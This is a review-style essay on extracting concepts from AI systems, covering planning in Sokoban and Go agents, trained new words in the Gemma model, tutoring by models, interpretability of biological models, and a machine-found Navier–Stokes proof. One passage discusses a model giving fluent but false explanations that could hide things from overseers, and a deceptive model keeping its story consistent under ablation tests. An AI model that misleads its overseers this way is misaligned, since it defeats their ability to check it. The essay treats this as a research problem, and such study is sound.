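The planning algorithm was easier to recover from a Sokoban agent than it would be from a chess network, for several reasons. Bush and colleagues could guess the important concepts because any Sokoban solution consists of the agent's steps and the boxes' pushes. We can't guess a concept in AlphaZero that no human has. A Sokoban plan also fits on the board as one direction per square, whereas a chess plan has to include the opponent's replies. And DRC uses the same three layers at every tick, so explaining one kernel explains many steps of the computation, while T82 has 15 layers with different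 weights.

DRC is also small, with 1.29 million parameters, about one eighty-fifth as many as T82. Inspecting channels by hand is practical for 96 of them but not for thousands. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, says that current research is limited to toy models or small parts of larger networks, and warns that results from toy models may not carry over.

Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a different kind of network might learn a different algorithm. Somewhat encouragingly, both groups found signs of plans in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, the type of convolutional network that AlphaZero uses. This shows that such a network can represent a plan, but it doesn't show that researchers can trace how the network builds one.

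Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, tried to trace how Leela Zero reads ladders, zigzag chases in Go. Unlike KataGo, Leela Zero has no hand-written input for ladders. A ladder works for the attacker unless one of the defender's stones, a "ladder breaker", stands in its path. Across 50 pairs of positions, Leela Zero typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7 percent without a breaker and 3.4 percent with one.

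Leela Zero has 40 layers with 256 channels each. Du judged the full circuit for ladders too large to extract, but found a bottleneck near the start, in channel 118 of the first five layers. No other channel had nearly as large an effect. Copying its values from a position with a ladder breaker into one without it produced 79.9 percent of the full effect, measured in log probability. This would correspond to the move's probability falling from 39.7 to about 5.6 percent.

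This shows where Leela Zero records whether the ladder works, but not how it computes this. It is like finding a path channel in the Sokoban agent without finding the kernels that fill it in. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help form the signal, but together they reproduced only 31.5 percent of the full effect. The analysis also covers only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, and Leela Zero uses separate machinery for each.

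Studying the weights did lead to one successful prediction. Du found that Leela Zero uses the top edge of the board to store information about passing, and that activations in the third row from the bottom also add to the score for passing. This suggested that rotating some positions would change how likely Leela Zero was to pass, although rotation makes no difference in Go. In an artificial example, passing was two to three times as likely in the orientation predicted to favor it.

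The ring attack on KataGo may be a good next target. In Go, an "eye" is an empty space enclosed by a group of stones, and a group with two eyes is normally safe from capture. An expert Go player commenting on Du's post suspects that these networks pass a partial count of eyes from stone to stone. In a ring, the count could travel all the way round and get added again, so the network would wrongly rate the group as safe. This resembles the way DRC passes a route from square to square, so researchers could test it similarly. They could look for the kernels that pass the count along, starting with the channels that Wang and colleagues linked to the ring attack. They could then block those kernels at one point in the ring and see whether KataGo rates the group as in danger.

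## Language models and scientific models

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search to find the better line in each position, and scored the grandmasters' answers by comparing them with AlphaZero's moves. Most subjects have no engine that can do either. The method also relied on other features of chess, and most of the substitutes for them in other subjects are weaker.

| What chess supplied | Language models | Biological models | Mathematics |
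|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Only for tasks such as programming | Unknown, and often what researchers want to find | Yes |
| A cheap check on answers | Ratings by people or other models | New patients or laboratory experiments | Software, if the proof is fully formal |
| A scale of strength | Test scores, which depend on the tasks | Accuracy on data the model hasn't seen | Problems solved |
| Records of what people know | Far too much text to search for a missing idea | Papers and incomplete databases | Papers and textbooks |
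| Experts who learn from examples | Depends on the task | Scientists, who also want a mechanism | Mathematicians, if they can follow the proof |

Having an easy way to check what a network has learned matters most. When a direction in a chess network represents a mistake, searching through possible moves will usually expose it. Without such a check, people can't tell whether an idea unique to the machine is a valid concept or an error.

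### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then usually apply reinforcement learning. In mathematics or programming, a program can often determine the reward for each response. For advice or an essay, the reward typically comes from people's ratings or from a model trained to predict those ratings, so the language model may learn what raters like rather than anything new to them.

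The training text also makes it harder to assign a concept to M−H, because a language model's surprising idea may come from an obscure book.

To look for ideas that a model learned through reinforcement learning, researchers could collect problems that it solves only after that stage. They could then fit a concept vector to its successful and failed attempts and teach the concept to the earlier version, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's checkpoints. They would need to rule out trivial explanations, such as the vector just making the model write longer answers.

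### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for concepts that people and machines don't share. Its example is a "sentiment neuron", an activation in a language model that correlates reasonably well with how positive a text is. Researchers who use this familiar name may assume that the neuron represents what people mean by sentiment, whereas with a new word they would remember to check.

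Hewitt and colleagues think the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were approaching human level, but that superhuman systems will probably widen it, so they don't expect larger models to simply come to share our concepts. Olah made much the same guess. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any new idea at length, but point out that people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one could never form a word like "houseboat". This is a good reason to name an idea that people will use often. A name matters less to someone who wants to learn one idea, since a chess player can use a plan without having a name for it.

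In their method, the new word is something a person can type into a prompt. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They add a word *w* to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, *E*<sub>w</sub>, leaving the rest of the model unchanged:

minimise over *E*<sub>w</sub> the average of *L*(*x*, *y*<sub>c</sub>, *y*<sub>r</sub>)

Here *x* is a prompt that contains the new word, *y*<sub>c</sub> is a response that shows the concept, and *y*<sub>r</sub> is one that doesn't. The loss *L* falls as the model becomes more likely to write *y*<sub>c</sub> and less likely to write *y*<sub>r</sub>. The pairs of responses serve the same purpose as the chosen and inferior lines in chess.

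The method can teach a human idea to a language model. Gemma, a small language model from Google, nearly always picked 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. Even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20 percent chance of finding the right number, while 10 random guesses would give a 69 percent chance. A new word trained on varied responses made Gemma's guesses much more diverse.

To learn something from Gemma, the researchers had it rate its own responses, then trained a new word, good<sub>M</sub>, on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. Gemma rated its responses 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for "extremely" good<sub>M</sub> ones, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good<sub>M</sub> ones. When the task was a tiramisu recipe, "extremely" good<sub>M</sub> produced effusive prose and "extremely not" good<sub>M</sub> produced a refusal on safety grounds. So Gemma seems to rate rich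 language highly and refusals poorly. This is useful to know, but it isn't a superhuman idea. Repeating the test with the ordinary word "good" would show whether the new word adds anything.

### Can a model define its own new word?

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven behaviours and then asked Gemma what the words meant. To check an answer, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured Gemma's behaviour. In the table, 0 is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100 is the behaviour in the training examples.

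| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words on average, but Gemma didn't write them alone. It answered a questionnaire about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini, summarised the answers. If the answers were flattering, for example, Gemini could have inferred the word's meaning from their style, even if Gemma never described it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

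A description can also pass the test by producing the behaviour in a different way. The description for wrong answers called for random words, strings of characters and incomplete sentences. It scored 127, so it produced answers even more wrong than the training examples, but random characters aren't what most people mean by a wrong answer.

Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 on the table's scale. It also cut the median response of one version of Gemini from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a "machine-only synonym". Not every odd noun has this effect, since another of Gemma's suggestions, "record", didn't shorten responses. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so similar training may explain why they share the synonym.

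The concept behind "lack" is brevity, which people already understand. A better candidate for a machine concept was "a response that Gemini finds more probable than a reference response", which nobody could write on request. Gemma produced such a response 67 percent of the time with a trained word and 28 percent with five examples in the prompt. Some of the gain may come from brevity, because the word also made short responses more common. Neither study tested whether a new word helps a person do a task better, which is the standard Schut and colleagues set for a concept.

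### Asking the model to teach

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) defines *agentic interpretability* as a conversation over many exchanges in which a model takes the initiative in helping a user understand it and keeps track of what the user knows. The paper's examples are hypothetical. In one, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model infers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", designs puzzles for that player and answers questions. A tutor like this could give players explanations, which the grandmasters did not receive.

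The tutor's explanation of its own moves may be wrong. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. If we attached a language model to T82 and asked about the puzzle where T82 retreats its queen instead of playing Qxf1+, it could give sensible reasons for the retreat without mentioning that an earlier layer ranked the winning move higher.

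How much a false explanation of the network matters depends on what it is used for. A player who does better on new puzzles after the lesson has learned something useful, even if the tutor's explanation is false. In oversight, a false explanation could hide what the overseer needs to find. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend methods that inspect the network directly when a model might be deceptive.

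They also suggest combining the two in "open-model surgery", in which researchers remove or amplify parts of the network while the model explains what changes. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers can see. The test would be stricter if the model had to predict the effect of each ablation before the researchers performed it. The researchers should compare its predictions with those of a second model that has read the same papers, since general knowledge about networks might be enough to predict the effects well.

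Conversations are also hard to compare, because each user asks different questions and gets a different lesson. Researchers could instead compare the results of players who use the tutor with those of players who spend the same time with a good chess engine and a human coach.

### A claimed discovery about Alzheimer's disease

Most scientific models learn by predicting parts of their data, such as the next letter in a stretch of DNA, rather than by reinforcement learning. They don't play a game in which they could beat people, but they may pick up patterns in data that no person could read through. Using them to find such patterns is close to the original idea of microscope AI.

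The clearest claim of a discovery is in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from January 2026. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model built by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades learned from DNA sequences and methylation, chemical marks on the DNA that affect how cells use it. Prima Mente had used the model's activations to detect Alzheimer's from DNA fragments in blood. It trained the detector on 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

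Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades' last layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to contribute most.

They then built a much simpler classifier that didn't use Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were selected most consistently when they resampled the training data. They tested this classifier, and others built from different measurements, on 25 people from a separate group.

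| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random person with Alzheimer's than to a random person without it, so guessing gets 0.5. Fragment length probably carries some information about who has the disease in this group. But the interval for its AUROC extends almost down to 0.5 and overlaps heavily with the interval for methylation, so 25 people aren't enough to show that fragment length works better than methylation. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

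*Life Sciences*, on Goodfire's website, calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained for general use). That seems premature, because validation in larger groups was still under way when Goodfire published, and no outside researchers seem to have repeated the test.

It is also unclear how much examining the model's internals contributed. Medical researchers already used fragment length to detect cancer, and anyone who had tried it on these blood samples could have built the same classifier. Goodfire's more modest claim is that examining the internals helped them choose which measurement to try first. This is plausible and useful, but one success can't show how often such hints are right. Researchers could find out by testing many hints from models alongside an equal number of suggestions from specialists.

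### Separating biology from artefacts

A group at the Stowers Institute, a biology research centre, dealt with the problem of artefacts more directly. Their method, PISA, traces a model's prediction at one position in the genome back to every DNA letter that influenced it. It works on the model's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't extract internal features. According to the announcement *Stowers scientists develop a new way to visualize what AI models learn* (2026), the group found and removed a technical bias in its data. It then found DNA sequences that help position nucleosomes, the spools that DNA wraps around, and that unexpectedly also mark the boundaries of larger folded regions. The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, but the announcement presents such findings as leads for further investigation.

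Features can also be less reliable than their labels suggest. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes a DNA language model trained on genomes from all kinds of life. One of its features seemed to mark prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this feature independently. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but gave noisy or unrelated signals in others. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2. The label is therefore roughly right, but the feature could easily mislead someone who relies on it in a new genome.

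Results are mixed when the goal is to learn how something works. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) traced circuits in a protein model. These circuits used less than 1 percent of the available features, retained up to 79 percent of the model's accuracy, and matched structural and functional patterns in proteins, such as those involved in binding.

Models of single cells look less promising. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) matched between 29 and 59 percent of features to entries in biological databases. Kendiukhov's *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) then compared the links between features with experiments that turn down individual genes. The links predicted the direction of the change correctly 56.4 percent of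 the time, only slightly better than chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the models have learned which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control which. An accurate account of such a model would therefore explain its predictions but little about how the cell works.

### What internals could add to a proof

Mathematical results can be checked with little effort, unlike results in biology. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations for fluid flow. The company published a write-up and a version of the proof in Lean, software that checks every step of a formal proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported soon afterwards that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the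 institute offering the prize had not accepted it. About two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct.

They had learned very little from its 166 pages, though. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

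Studying the system's internals would add almost nothing to our confidence in the proof, because Lean checks the steps the same way whoever wrote them. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the right problem. If the internals are useful, it will be for understanding. A reader can verify that a proof works, as with one of AlphaZero's winning lines, and still have no idea how to find the next one.

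But researchers can look in easier places first. Mathematicians can rewrite the proof, and OpenAI has a written record of how the system found it. About 10,000 agents (copies of the model working together) exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem, according to International Business Times. If the key idea is in those messages, researchers don't need to extract it from the model's activations.

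The models' internals might explain choices that the agents never wrote down, such as why one agent pursued a particular construction and dropped another. Researchers could compare activations from attempts that led to a verified result with those from dead ends, and look for a direction that separates them. As in chess, this direction might only reflect how well an attempt is going, so they would have to test it on other problems. They could then use it to choose examples, and test whether mathematicians who study those examples make more progress on related problems than a group that studies only the proof.

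For now, only OpenAI could do this, because it hasn't released the system. Even with full access, researchers might not find the idea in any single pass through the network, because it may have developed gradually as thousands of agents built on each other's messages.
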